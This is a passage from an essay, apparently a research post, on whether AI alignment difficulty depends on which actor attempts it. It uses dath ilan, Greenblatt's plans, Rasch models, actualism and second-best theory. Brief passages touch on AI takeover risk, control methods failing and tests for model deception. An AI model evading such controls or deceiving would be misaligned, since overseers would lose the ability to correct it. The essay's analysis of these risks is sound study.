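All six actors are human, and none of them reasons perfectly. Even dath ilan's Keepers expect to be wrong about one forecast in thirty. Each case also relies on a claim about what would happen if such people tried to align AI. Philosophers call such a claim a counterfactual, even though the "if" part may be true. For example, a doctor can say that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now, and use this as evidence that he took it. So a forecast for Greenblatt's Plan D is the same kind of claim as a forecast for dath ilan, although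 some company may well follow Plan D.

The cases are hard to rank because their estimates measure different things. Only two are probabilities. The textbook estimate is a length of time, and Olah's scale uses labels that Dearnaley later converted into person-years. The standards of success also differ. The 97 percent was originally a forecast that people would return from cryonic storage, whereas Greenblatt's percentages are for AI takeover, which is only one of the things that could prevent their return.

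### A relative fact is still a fact

The argument for naming a reference actor is that once somebody has stated who is trying, what resources they have and what counts as success, there is a fact about how likely they are to succeed, even if nobody knows it. Similarly, whether a ladder is long enough depends on the wall, but it is a matter of fact once someone has picked a wall. A person who says that alignment is hard for a company with three months to spare and easy for a world with fifty years is making two factual claims, either of which could be false.

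The percentages people publish are not quite these facts, because they can also reflect the forecaster's ignorance of how hard the problem is. In the earlier invented example, a strong civilization had a 95 percent chance on an easy problem profile and a 60 percent chance on a hard one, and a forecaster who didn't know which profile was real gave it 81 percent. Only one profile was real, so the civilization's actual chance was either 95 or 60 percent. The forecaster's number would change with new evidence even if the civilization and the AI stayed the same. Greenblatt's numbers presumably include some of this ignorance. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* describes Yudkowsky as thinking that dath ilan would succeed "in 97% of worlds", which sounds like a frequency. If those worlds differ in how hard the problem is, the 97% is an average over technical facts that he doesn't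 know.

One might object that computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how many steps the best possible method needs, which doesn't depend on who runs it. They have to assume some kind of computer, but the choice makes little difference for most purposes, because ordinary computers can simulate one another without becoming drastically slower.

But this measures the work of carrying out the best method, not the work of finding it. OpenAI's method for 3-SAT would have needed just as many steps in 1999, when nobody had it. In *AGI Ruin*, the six months with the textbook are a rough guess at the work of carrying out alignment, and the hundred years of retries are a rough guess at the work of finding out how. People who ask how hard alignment is mostly want to know how hard it is to find a method, and how long that takes depends on who is searching.

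### Actors described too loosely

People often say that a *coordinated* civilization would manage alignment. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky whether his outlook was so grim mainly for technical or social reasons. He answered that the difficulties were technical. He expected everybody to die even in a vastly better social situation, because a handful of cooperating projects could not stop someone else from building AGI three months or two years later. A handful of major governments could not stop this either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

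Dath ilan is coordinated too, and he gives it excellent odds. So his estimate of a "coordinated" actor's chance of success can be close to zero or close to one, depending on whether the word covers a few projects or an entire planet. His answer also shows how loosely people use "technical". His reason is that other people would build AGI, which sounds like a social problem. He presumably means that no project would have an AI both safe enough and powerful enough to stop them.

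*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a much more specific actor, a responsible leading company that is willing to slow down for several months. People who disagree about its chances are at least talking about the same company. The company develops AI up to a planned level of capability and then pauses, but it might slow down differently if it had a large lead, or if its methods for controlling AI stopped working before that level. According to the roadmap, accepting some risk at the earlier stages, rather than pausing at the point where control might fail, probably reduces the overall risk because it leaves more time to make the handoff to AI researchers safe.

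A loose description of the actor leaves the question meaningful but allows a range of answers. For example, the leading company in Greenblatt's Plan C has between two and nine months, and a company with nine months may do considerably better than one with two. Adding detail narrows the range, but complete detail would be useless. If someone specified every employee, every bug and every random number used in training, the company's chance of success would be either 100 percent or zero. Any percentage in between depends on leaving something out, and whoever describes the actor decides what.

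### Competence that already includes success

"Any competent civilization would align its AI" cannot be false if "competent" means "able to align AI". It would be true even if alignment were impossible, since there would then be no competent civilizations. Few people would choose that definition deliberately, but it is easy to adopt a similar one by accident.

Carlsmith describes safety progress as a civilization's ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. A civilization with enough of this ability, and the sense to wait until it has enough, avoids catastrophe almost by definition. His examples of safety progress, such as stronger computer security, are more informative than the definition because people can observe them without first knowing whether the civilization will survive.

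The adequate AI project has a similar weakness because of how MIRI arrived at the idea. According to the 2017 summary that Bensinger quotes in the comments on Yudkowsky's checklist, MIRI started with the outcome it wanted, asked what would most likely lead to it, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do today. The most plausible explanation it could find for a good long-run outcome was that an operationally adequate project had used AI to end the period of danger.

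This is a sensible way to make plans, but it concerns the chance that there was an adequate project *given* success, which could be very different from the chance of success given an adequate project. Every lottery winner bought a ticket, for example, even though almost everyone who buys one loses. MIRI didn't confuse the two, and wrote in the same summary that it expected alignment to be highly difficult. A reader who saw only the list of requirements might still think that meeting them would be enough for success.

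The remedy is to describe competence in terms someone could check before anyone attempts alignment. Greenblatt's months of lead time meet this condition. So does the Keepers' forecasting record, at least within the story, because most of their forecasts concern other subjects. Their accuracy in those subjects might not carry over to AI, so a claim based on it could turn out to be wrong, which makes it better than a claim that is true whatever happens.

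### When the ideal actor has a different problem

A very capable actor may succeed partly by choosing an easier problem. MIRI's 2017 summary says that most approaches to AGI probably could not be aligned afterwards without delays of several years, so developers would have to steer research early towards designs that were relatively easy to understand and align. They should also give the AI only the capabilities needed to end the danger, since MIRI expected each additional one to make alignment substantially harder.

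Dath ilan goes further and holds back computing altogether. If it ever builds an aligned superintelligence, the machine may have little in common with the networks that AI companies train today. Its 97 percent would then be very weak evidence of how hard those networks are to align.

Philosophers call a general form of this mistake the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope identified in 1978. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, explains that it threatens any attempt to define what something is like now by what would happen to it in other circumstances. Suppose we say that a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. Now imagine a shy chameleon that is green when alone but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. On this definition the chameleon is red even when it is alone and green, because introducing observers changes the colour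 they were supposed to report.

In another of Suikkanen's examples, a squash player with a violent temper has just lost a match, and he will hit his opponent if he goes to shake her hand. Suppose that an action is good if a fully rational person would want to do it. A fully rational version of the player would be calm and would want to shake hands, so the definition implies that the actual player should go to shake hands, even though he would hit her.

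The reference actor can take the role of the observers. If "how hard our alignment problem is" means "how likely an ideal civilization would be to solve it", we have to imagine the ideal civilization in our place. But an ideal civilization would not have spent years racing to train systems that nobody understands, so putting it in our place removes part of the problem we wanted to measure.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs, and most of them have a counterpart here. David Lewis proposed holding fixed whatever in the object produces the effect, which for the chameleon would mean keeping its skin as it was before anyone looked. The counterpart is to give dath ilan's researchers the same networks and rivals that OpenAI has and ask how they would do. This question has a definite answer, but the answer leaves out dath ilan's best decision, which was to avoid that situation.

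Crispin Wright's repair limits the definition to cases where the special circumstances actually hold. We could then say how hard alignment is only in a world that contains a dath ilan. Michael Smith's repair has the ideal person advise the actual one. The calm version of the squash player, who knows about the actual player's temper, would tell him to walk away. This advice is about what somebody ought to do rather than how likely they are to succeed, so it does not provide a measure of difficulty.

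Suikkanen mainly criticizes a moral theory on which an act is wrong if perfectly rational deliberators would agree to live by a code that forbids it. Such deliberators would never settle disagreements by coercion, and they would all know this. They would leave a rule against coercion out of their code because they would have no use for it and it would make the code harder to teach. The theory then fails to condemn coercion among people like us. Similarly, a civilization that never builds AI in a hurry would have little reason to find out how to align an AI built in a hurry, so its success at aligning its own AI would not show that a method for doing so exists.

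A revised version of the theory uses the rules those ideal people would adopt if they had to live in our circumstances, and Suikkanen finds the opposite mistake in it. In our world, where most rich people give little to charity, the ideal people might decide to give an enormous amount each. That would be far too much in their own world, where everyone gives a fair share. Similarly, the amount of safety work that alignment requires of an AI company depends on what everyone else is doing. On Yudkowsky's view, a company with careless rivals has to align a much more powerful AI than a company whose rivals are all careful.

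Nicholas Southwood, who devised the theory, later described the underlying difficulty as finding an imaginary situation that is demanding enough but still sensitive to what we are actually like. Choosing a reference actor involves the same compromise. Dath ilan is so far from us that it may face a different problem from ours. Greenblatt's companies under Plans C and D are close enough to face nearly the same problem, but we learn correspondingly little from them about what a really careful world could do.

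One could reply that choosing a better design is part of solving the alignment problem. If the task is to get a safe superintelligence by any route, dath ilan deserves full credit for taking the easy one, but it doesn't if the task is to make a particular kind of network safe. If the task is only to avoid catastrophe, a civilization can succeed by building nothing. Each task has a definite difficulty for a given actor, but those difficulties could be very different. So anyone who wants a definite answer has to specify what the actor starts with and which choices remain open, as well as the actor, the resources and the standard of success.

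### Difficulty in an exam

People who design exams have a precise way of relating a problem's difficulty to the person attempting it. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch gave the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

In this model, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. On a question with a difficulty of 2, someone with an ability of 4 has an 88 percent chance, and someone with an ability of 0 has a 12 percent chance. Their odds of success are about 7.4 to 1 and 1 to 7.4, so the stronger person's odds are about 55 times better, and that ratio would be the same on every other question.

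Rasch wanted comparisons of difficulty between questions not to depend on who answered them. Under his formula, if one question is harder than another for one person, it is harder for everyone. This is about as close as difficulty could come to being a fact about the problem alone.

Even here, difficulty has no natural zero, so someone has to choose one before a difficulty of 12 means anything. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. A person with an ability of 14 facing a question with a difficulty of 12 still has an 88 percent chance of answering correctly.

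Naming a reference actor is one way to decide where zero falls on the difficulty scale. If we set the ability of the people in Greenblatt's Plan A to zero, the difficulty of avoiding takeover is about −2.6, which gives them their 93 percent chance of avoiding it. If we set the ability of the people in Plan E to zero instead, the difficulty is about 1.1, which gives them their 25 percent chance. Greenblatt's beliefs are the same in both cases, and only the zero point has moved, much as 0 degrees Celsius and 273 kelvins are the same temperature.

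If every problem fitted Rasch's model, the choice of reference actor would matter no more than the choice between Celsius and kelvins. Dath ilan and a careless company would have very different chances of aligning an AI, but if aligning an AI was harder than landing on the Moon for one of them, it would be harder for the other too.

### Problems that change places

Real exam questions don't all behave like this. Some separate strong candidates from weak ones much more sharply than others do, and test designers often allow for this with a second number for each question:

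P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(ability − b)).

Here b is the difficulty, which is still the ability that gives a 50 percent chance, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance rises as ability increases. Suppose that problem one has a = 1 and b = 0, and problem two has a = 3 and b = 0.5. The chances of success are:

| Ability | Problem one | Problem two | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1% | Two |
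| 0 | 50% | 18% | Two |
| 0.75 | 68% | 68% | Neither |
| 2 | 88% | 99% | One |

The curves cross at an ability of 0.75, so people below that level find problem two harder and people above it find problem one harder. Problem two might depend on one method that only strong candidates know. Luck might matter more in problem one, so that weak candidates sometimes succeed and strong ones sometimes fail. Ranking the problems by b would make problem two the harder one, but that ranking is correct only for people below 0.75.

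So there may be no fact about which of two problems is harder until somebody says for whom. In Rasch's original formula, changing the reference actor shifts the difficulty of every problem by the same amount. If the problems have different slopes, changing the actor can also change their order.

This applies to alignment only by analogy. Exam designers estimate these numbers from many candidates' answers to many questions, whereas no civilization has attempted to align a superintelligence. The standard models also assume that nobody copies or works in a group, but AI companies learn from one another and hire one another's staff, and one company's failure could kill everybody else. Nobody can calculate a slope for alignment, but curves can cross whenever success depends on ability more strongly for one problem than for another, and there is no obvious reason why alignment should depend on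 it exactly as strongly as rocketry does.

Some disagreements about alignment resemble disagreements about the slope. For example, Yudkowsky believes that a little more effort would turn a real chance of survival into a risk below 5 percent, which implies a steep curve. Going from a 50 percent chance of success to 95 percent takes about 1 extra unit of ability if the slope is 3, and about 2.9 if it is 1.

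Greenblatt's estimates also rise a lot between Plan E and Plan A, but they determine only the slope multiplied by the difference in ability, which is about 3.7. The difference could be 3.7 units with a slope of 1, or about 1.2 units with a slope of 3. Someone could therefore accept both of his percentages and still not know whether Plan A requires an enormous improvement in how people behave or a fairly modest one that greatly changes the risk.

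There may also be more than one kind of ability. Exam designers watch for questions on which two groups of equal overall ability score differently, such as an arithmetic problem about cricket that puzzles children who have never seen a match. Olah's scale has a similar weakness, because P versus NP needs rare talent more than money and labour. According to *How hard a problem is alignment*, mathematicians have made some progress on it, mainly by proving that three lines of attack cannot work. A government with a vast budget and hardly any mathematicians would have a better chance with Apollo than with P versus NP, while the reverse would be true of a small country with brilliant mathematicians and no factories. Neither is simply more able than the other, so they could not learn even from a precise position on the scale which problem would be harder for them.

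### What is left to choose

Naming the actor, the resources, the starting point and the standard of success fixes much of the question. People can then be right or wrong about the actor's chances and about whether one actor would do better than another at the same task. They can also discover that they agree. If one person calls alignment easy because dath ilan would manage it, and another calls it hard because today's companies would not, they may not disagree about any fact about AI.

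Which actor to name depends on what somebody wants to know, and the facts don't determine that. Someone who wonders whether humanity should ever build a superintelligence has a reason to ask about a patient and careful civilization, because if alignment is too hard for that civilization, it is too hard for everyone. To decide whether to worry about the next ten years, a person has to ask about the companies and governments that exist. These two people may still argue about which question is more urgent, and a better estimate of either civilization's chance of success won't settle that argument.

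The choice of actor matters most between the two ends of Olah's scale, where Hubinger, Dearnaley and Greenblatt all put most of their probability. It matters less near either end, because every actor would fail if nobody could align a superintelligence, and nearly all would succeed if it took no special effort. The exceptions would be those who built a dangerous AI on purpose. The labels at the two ends, "trivial" and "impossible", are also the only ones that don't refer to a particular project.

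Instead of choosing a single actor, one can give the chances of many, as Greenblatt does with his five plans and as Larsen's success curve would do for every length of lead time. This is more informative than one number or label, but someone still has to choose which variable goes on the horizontal axis. A curve plotted against years of lead time compares actors that differ only in how long they have, so whoever draws it must first decide how honest, skilled and united they all are.

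## What an idealized benchmark hides

Even a correct estimate of how well an ideal civilization would handle alignment can mislead people who use it to decide what to do themselves. Dath ilan restrains computing in secret and lets its Keepers steer policy without giving reasons. A real government that copied this would be secretive too, but the people running it would not be as honest as the Keepers.

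### Advice that does not carry over

A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student finds a less helpful reader and gets a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes them, the student gets no job. Procrastinate could easily write the comments, but if she agreed to, she never would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original example to Holly Smith in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version about a book review in 1986.

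Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, who think that what someone ought to do now depends on what she would do later. On their view, Procrastinate should accept only if she would then do the work, so she should decline. Possibilists think it depends on what she *could* do later. They say she should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to her.

An AI developer could be in Procrastinate's position. Suppose its best course is to take the lead from a rival and then slow down to work on safety, like the company in Greenblatt's Plan C. Suppose also that once it was in front it would not slow down, because investors would want the next model. To put invented numbers on this, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the developer leads and slows down, 30 percent if it leaves the lead to the rival, and 40 percent if it leads and keeps going, since the rival would then hurry too.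 If the chance that it would slow down is p, taking the lead carries a risk of

10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p percent,

which is below 30 percent only if p is more than one third. A company's record is some evidence about p. OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks or less, whereas Plan C calls for months.

Possibilists reply that this excuses the agent. The developer could slow down, and if its unwillingness to do so cancels its duty to lead responsibly, then we can demand less of a company that behaves worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the extreme case of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he should kill one today, even though he could kill nobody.

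Possibilists don't have to help an impatient company take the lead, because they distinguish what the company ought to do from what it ought to do *given* that it won't do the best thing. They also distinguish both from what an adviser should say. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines that hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what he is told. The adults should obviously tell him to turn left. An investor or a government deciding whether to back a company can likewise treat its impatience as a given, but the people who run the company can't, because they are the ones being impatient.

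Jackson and Pargetter accept part of this. They think Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write. This looks like a contradiction because she can't do both. Their answer, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that she could still do everything she ought to. She ought to say no only because she wouldn't write if she said yes. If she did say yes and write, she would no longer have that reason to say no. So it can be true that a company ought to take the lead and slow down, but false that it ought to take the lead.

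Possibilism can also be too lenient. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who will give to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He *could* play video games tonight and still give tomorrow, which would be just as good, so possibilists have to permit the games, even though he will then give nothing. By the same reasoning, a company that could slow down on its own need not sign a contract that would force it to. This is a serious weakness in possibilism if the company would slow down only under the contract.

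### Meeting only some of the conditions

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), David Estlund connects Procrastinate with a more general feature of things that are good as a package. It is good to have steak and steak sauce, but it doesn't follow that it is good to have steak sauce, because there may be no steak.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the economic version in 1956 in their general theory of second best. An economy is at its optimum only if it meets several conditions at once. If it cannot meet one of them, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when an economy violates two or more conditions, removing one violation is not certain to help, and adding another might. For example, a monopoly that pollutes a river charges high prices, which reduce its sales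 and therefore its pollution. If regulators break up the monopoly but cannot control the pollution, people get cheaper goods and a dirtier river, and may be worse off overall.

Yudkowsky's checklist for an adequate AI project asks for both trustworthy leaders and secrecy. The following chances of success are invented:

| | Secret project | Open project |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy leaders | 60% | 50% |
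| Untrustworthy leaders | 10% | 25% |

Secrecy stops rivals from copying the work of trustworthy leaders, but it also hides what untrustworthy ones are doing. If an open project with untrustworthy leaders became secret, it would meet one more requirement on the list, but its chance of success would fall from 25 to 10 percent. Something similar happened in the AI 2040 team's exercises when governments restricted computing power but kept research closed.

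The theorem shows only that partial progress *may* fail to help. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that when people can reach neither the optimum nor the second best, meeting the conditions one at a time is the best policy in quite general circumstances. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) disputes this, arguing that the effect of any one change depends on its context.

Whether one feature of an ideal AI project helps without the others probably depends on the feature. The value of secrecy or a long lead depends heavily on who has it. Better tests for deception would be useful to almost any company, because a company is safer if it finds out that its model is lying. Somebody choosing which features to adopt could start with those that are useful even when most of the others are missing.

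The problem may apply to principles as well as policies. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that it does, contrary to the usual view. For example, everyone would be safer if all developers followed the principle "Developers should be cautious", but if only the most responsible developer follows it, a less responsible one may build superintelligence first.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

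When people say alignment is too hard for us, part of the difficulty may be that we are unwilling to do what it takes. Estlund suggests that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this test, nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, because trying doesn't help, although it might happen by chance. Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road, is able to dispose of it properly, even if he is so selfish that he cannot bring himself to do it. Estlund thinks it would be silly to conclude that Bill is therefore not required to.

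Estlund argues that even if every human being had the same excuse as Bill, it would still be a bad excuse for each of them. "No company would ever slow down" is therefore a prediction about companies, and doesn't show that any of them is unable to slow down.

By Estlund's test, a leading developer can spend six months on safety before its next model, because it would tend to succeed if it tried and didn't give up. A project to align a superintelligence might still fail under those conditions, and if it would tend to fail, it lacks the ability. Getting the whole industry to slow down is more complicated. Russell says that company heads cannot disarm unilaterally. Each could halt their own laboratory, at least until investors replaced them, but could not halt the others however hard they tried. All the companies, together with their investors and governments, could slow the industry, so what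 looks like inability in each company head can be unwillingness in the group.

This affects who can fairly blame a failure on difficulty. In the earlier invented example of two methods, the rushed one failed 90 times in 100 on a hard problem and the slow one 40 times. If the slow method works whenever the rushed one would have, 50 of the 90 failures were avoidable. A company that rushed, failed and blamed the difficulty of the problem would therefore have a good excuse in only 40 of those 90 cases. On the easy problem, it would have one in only 5 of its 20 failures. The worst kind of failure would leave no survivors to judge the excuse, so it matters mainly beforehand, when people decide whether something is too hard to be worth trying.

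An obvious reply is that some motives are as hard to change as any physical obstacle. Estlund leaves open whether phobias, addictions and compulsions excuse people. He argues that someone who is unable to will something may still be able to do it. The political theorist David Wiens challenged this claim, and Estlund defends it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). If investors keep replacing cautious executives with bolder ones, the companies' unwillingness to slow down might be more predictable than most technical facts.

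A forecaster can ignore the difference between a company that cannot slow down and one that will not, since the second is no safer than the first. Estlund makes a similar point about practical proposals. He discusses an economy imagined by Joseph Carens, in which people try to earn as much as they can even though taxes then make all incomes equal. Nobody should set up such an economy if people would stop working hard, though it might still be true that a just society would set it up *and* work hard. Similarly, governments might have a duty to sign an AI treaty and keep it, even though a government that expects the other side to cheat has good reason not to sign.

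The distinction also matters for anyone trying to change the outcome. Estlund points out that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and rewards they face. A fine for skipping safety tests can make a reluctant company run them, but it can't produce a theory that nobody has thought of.

### One figure for many developers

"Our civilization" also covers many actors who may have very different chances. Suppose that ten developers could each cause a disaster, and that each independently avoids it with a probability of 95 percent. The chance that all ten avoid it is

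0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Anyone who judged this civilization by its typical developer would greatly overestimate its chances. For the joint probability of success to be 95 percent, each developer would need about a 99.5 percent chance, which means cutting its risk to roughly a tenth of the original. With five such developers instead of ten, the joint chance would be 77 percent. With ten developers who each halved their risk, it would be 78 percent.

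The average is even more misleading when developers' chances differ. If nine developers each have a 99 percent chance of avoiding disaster and one has a 60 percent chance, the average is still about 95 percent, but the chance that all ten avoid disaster is only 55 percent. Gray Swan's tests suggest that real developers' models differ greatly.

Real developers are not independent either, since they share ideas and staff and face the same technical facts. If all ten used a single method that either worked everywhere or failed everywhere, with a 5 percent chance of failure, they would succeed or fail together and the joint chance would be 95 percent. A less extreme assumption is that alignment has an 80 percent chance of being easy, in which case each developer succeeds 99 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance of being hard, in which case each succeeds 79 percent of the time. Every developer's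 overall chance is still 95 percent. If they are independent apart from facing the same problem, the joint chance is

0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Rivalry can lower the joint chance instead. One developer's caution may give a careless competitor time to overtake it, so that different developers fail in different circumstances. In the worst case, no two would ever fail together, and the ten 5 percent risks would add up to a 50 percent risk that one of them fails. Ten developers who each have a 95 percent chance of success could therefore have a joint chance anywhere between 50 and 95 percent.

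Someone who gives a single figure for a civilization may have taken all this into account. Greenblatt's 7 and 75 percent are risks for the whole world, not for an average company. The multiplication also assumes that all ten developers eventually run a dangerous AI. If governments licensed only one project, or the first developer to succeed stopped the rest, as Yudkowsky has proposed, there would be fewer chances for something to go wrong.

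A single figure still doesn't show where an improvement would help most. In the unequal example, improving the worst developer's chance from 60 to 99 percent would raise the joint chance from 55 to 90 percent. Making the other nine perfect would raise it only to 60 percent.

### Two people who agree that it is too hard

Two people can agree that alignment is too hard for us and have almost opposite reasons. Suppose that success requires governments and companies to work carefully, and that careful work then has some chance of being enough. Two pessimists might hold these views:

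| | Chance of careful work | Chance that careful work succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical pessimist | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Political pessimist | 25% | 80% | 20% |

If the United States and China agreed to slow down and inspectors confirmed the slowdown, careful work would almost certainly happen. The political pessimist's estimate would rise to almost 80 percent, but the technical pessimist's only to about 25. If researchers instead found a reliable way to read an AI's motives, careful work would be almost sure to succeed, and the technical pessimist's estimate would rise to about 80 percent and the political pessimist's to 25.

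Russell and Yudkowsky are roughly such a pair. Russell is pessimistic mainly about companies and governments, and Yudkowsky about the technical problem, so news of a strict licensing law should cheer Russell much more than Yudkowsky.

The technical pessimist and the political pessimist could both support a halt, the first because it stops companies from building something nobody can align, and the second because it gives governments time to make companies careful. They would probably disagree about when to end it. The political pessimist would want to see inspections working, while the technical pessimist would want a new theory, which might take decades. If a treaty had to specify how the halt would end, this disagreement would come out before anyone signed.

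### Whether comparisons need an ideal

Political philosophers have long argued about whether it helps to describe a perfect society. John Rawls asked what principles would govern a fully just one. Amartya Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, objects that people can compare two imperfect societies without knowing those principles. People can choose between a Picasso and a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture, and knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Likewise, giving medical insurance to the 40 million people in the United States who lacked it would make the country more just, even if all its other problems remained.

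Sen also denies that people can rank societies by their distance from the ideal. One society may restrict liberty and another may distribute income unfairly, and a description of the ideal doesn't determine which is further from it. Similarly, one AI company may have excellent security but reckless leaders, while another has careful leaders but poor security. A list of the adequate project's features doesn't determine which company is closer to it.

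Laura Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice*, replies that Sen's comparisons are too easy. People need no theory at all, perfect or otherwise, to see that arbitrary arrest is unjust. They do need one for harder questions, such as whether a society that arrests some citizens arbitrarily is worse than one that leaves some in destitution. She thinks working out consistent answers to such questions gradually produces a picture of what justice requires.

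She also thinks that people can follow an ideal's principles without copying its institutions. A racially prejudiced society may need affirmative action to give everyone equal opportunities, although the same policy would violate equal opportunity in a society without prejudice. Rawls's ideal is therefore less vulnerable to the conditional fallacy, since it allows for the circumstances people are actually in. An admirer of dath ilan could similarly adopt its refusal to build machines it cannot control without adopting its secrecy.

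Valentini's defence works better for justice than for alignment. Hard questions about justice are often about which of two things matters more, and thinking about a perfect society may help people decide. But whether an outside inspector or six more months of lead time would reduce the risk from AI more is mostly a question of cause and effect, and imagining a civilization that has both doesn't help answer it. Carlsmith's comparison of a civilization with and without some improvement is closer to what Sen recommends, and it is enough for this purpose.

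The case for an ideal is stronger when reform takes a long time. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) gives the example of a more just society that people can reach only by sacrificing one generation for those that follow, and argues that theorizing about such choices requires an account of the ideal. Gaus (2018) describes how some philosophers compare reformers to mountaineers. Height represents how just a society is, and horizontal distance represents how far its arrangements are from those of the ideal society. The climbers may have to go down before they can reach the highest peak, and if they only took steps upward, they would stop at the nearest summit.

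A halt to AI development would be a descent of this kind. People would go without medicines and wealth that AI might have provided, in return for a safer position later. But a government that accepts this loss may never reach the safer position, for example if an agreement to slow down collapsed and a faster race followed. Small changes are also much easier to judge than a distant ideal. Nobody has seen how well a civilization like dath ilan would actually do, so giving up something certain to approach it is risky.

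An ideal can also separate what is impossible from what is unlikely. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, argues that a standard of justice may be correct even if no society will meet it. Similarly, a low estimate of today's companies' chances of aligning AI doesn't show that alignment is impossible, since a better civilization might succeed easily. Even if a modestly better civilization also failed, a still better one might succeed.

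Sen points out that people don't need to know about Everest to compare Kilimanjaro with McKinley. They do need to know its height to find out whether any mountain on Earth is higher than 9,000 metres. The ideal is useful here in the same way, for finding out whether anyone could align a superintelligence. If the most capable civilization possible would fail, people should put their effort into not building a superintelligence. But no one can measure such a civilization the way they can measure Everest. To be confident that it would fail, a person would need an argument that no method could work, and that argument would be just as convincing without imagining the civilization.
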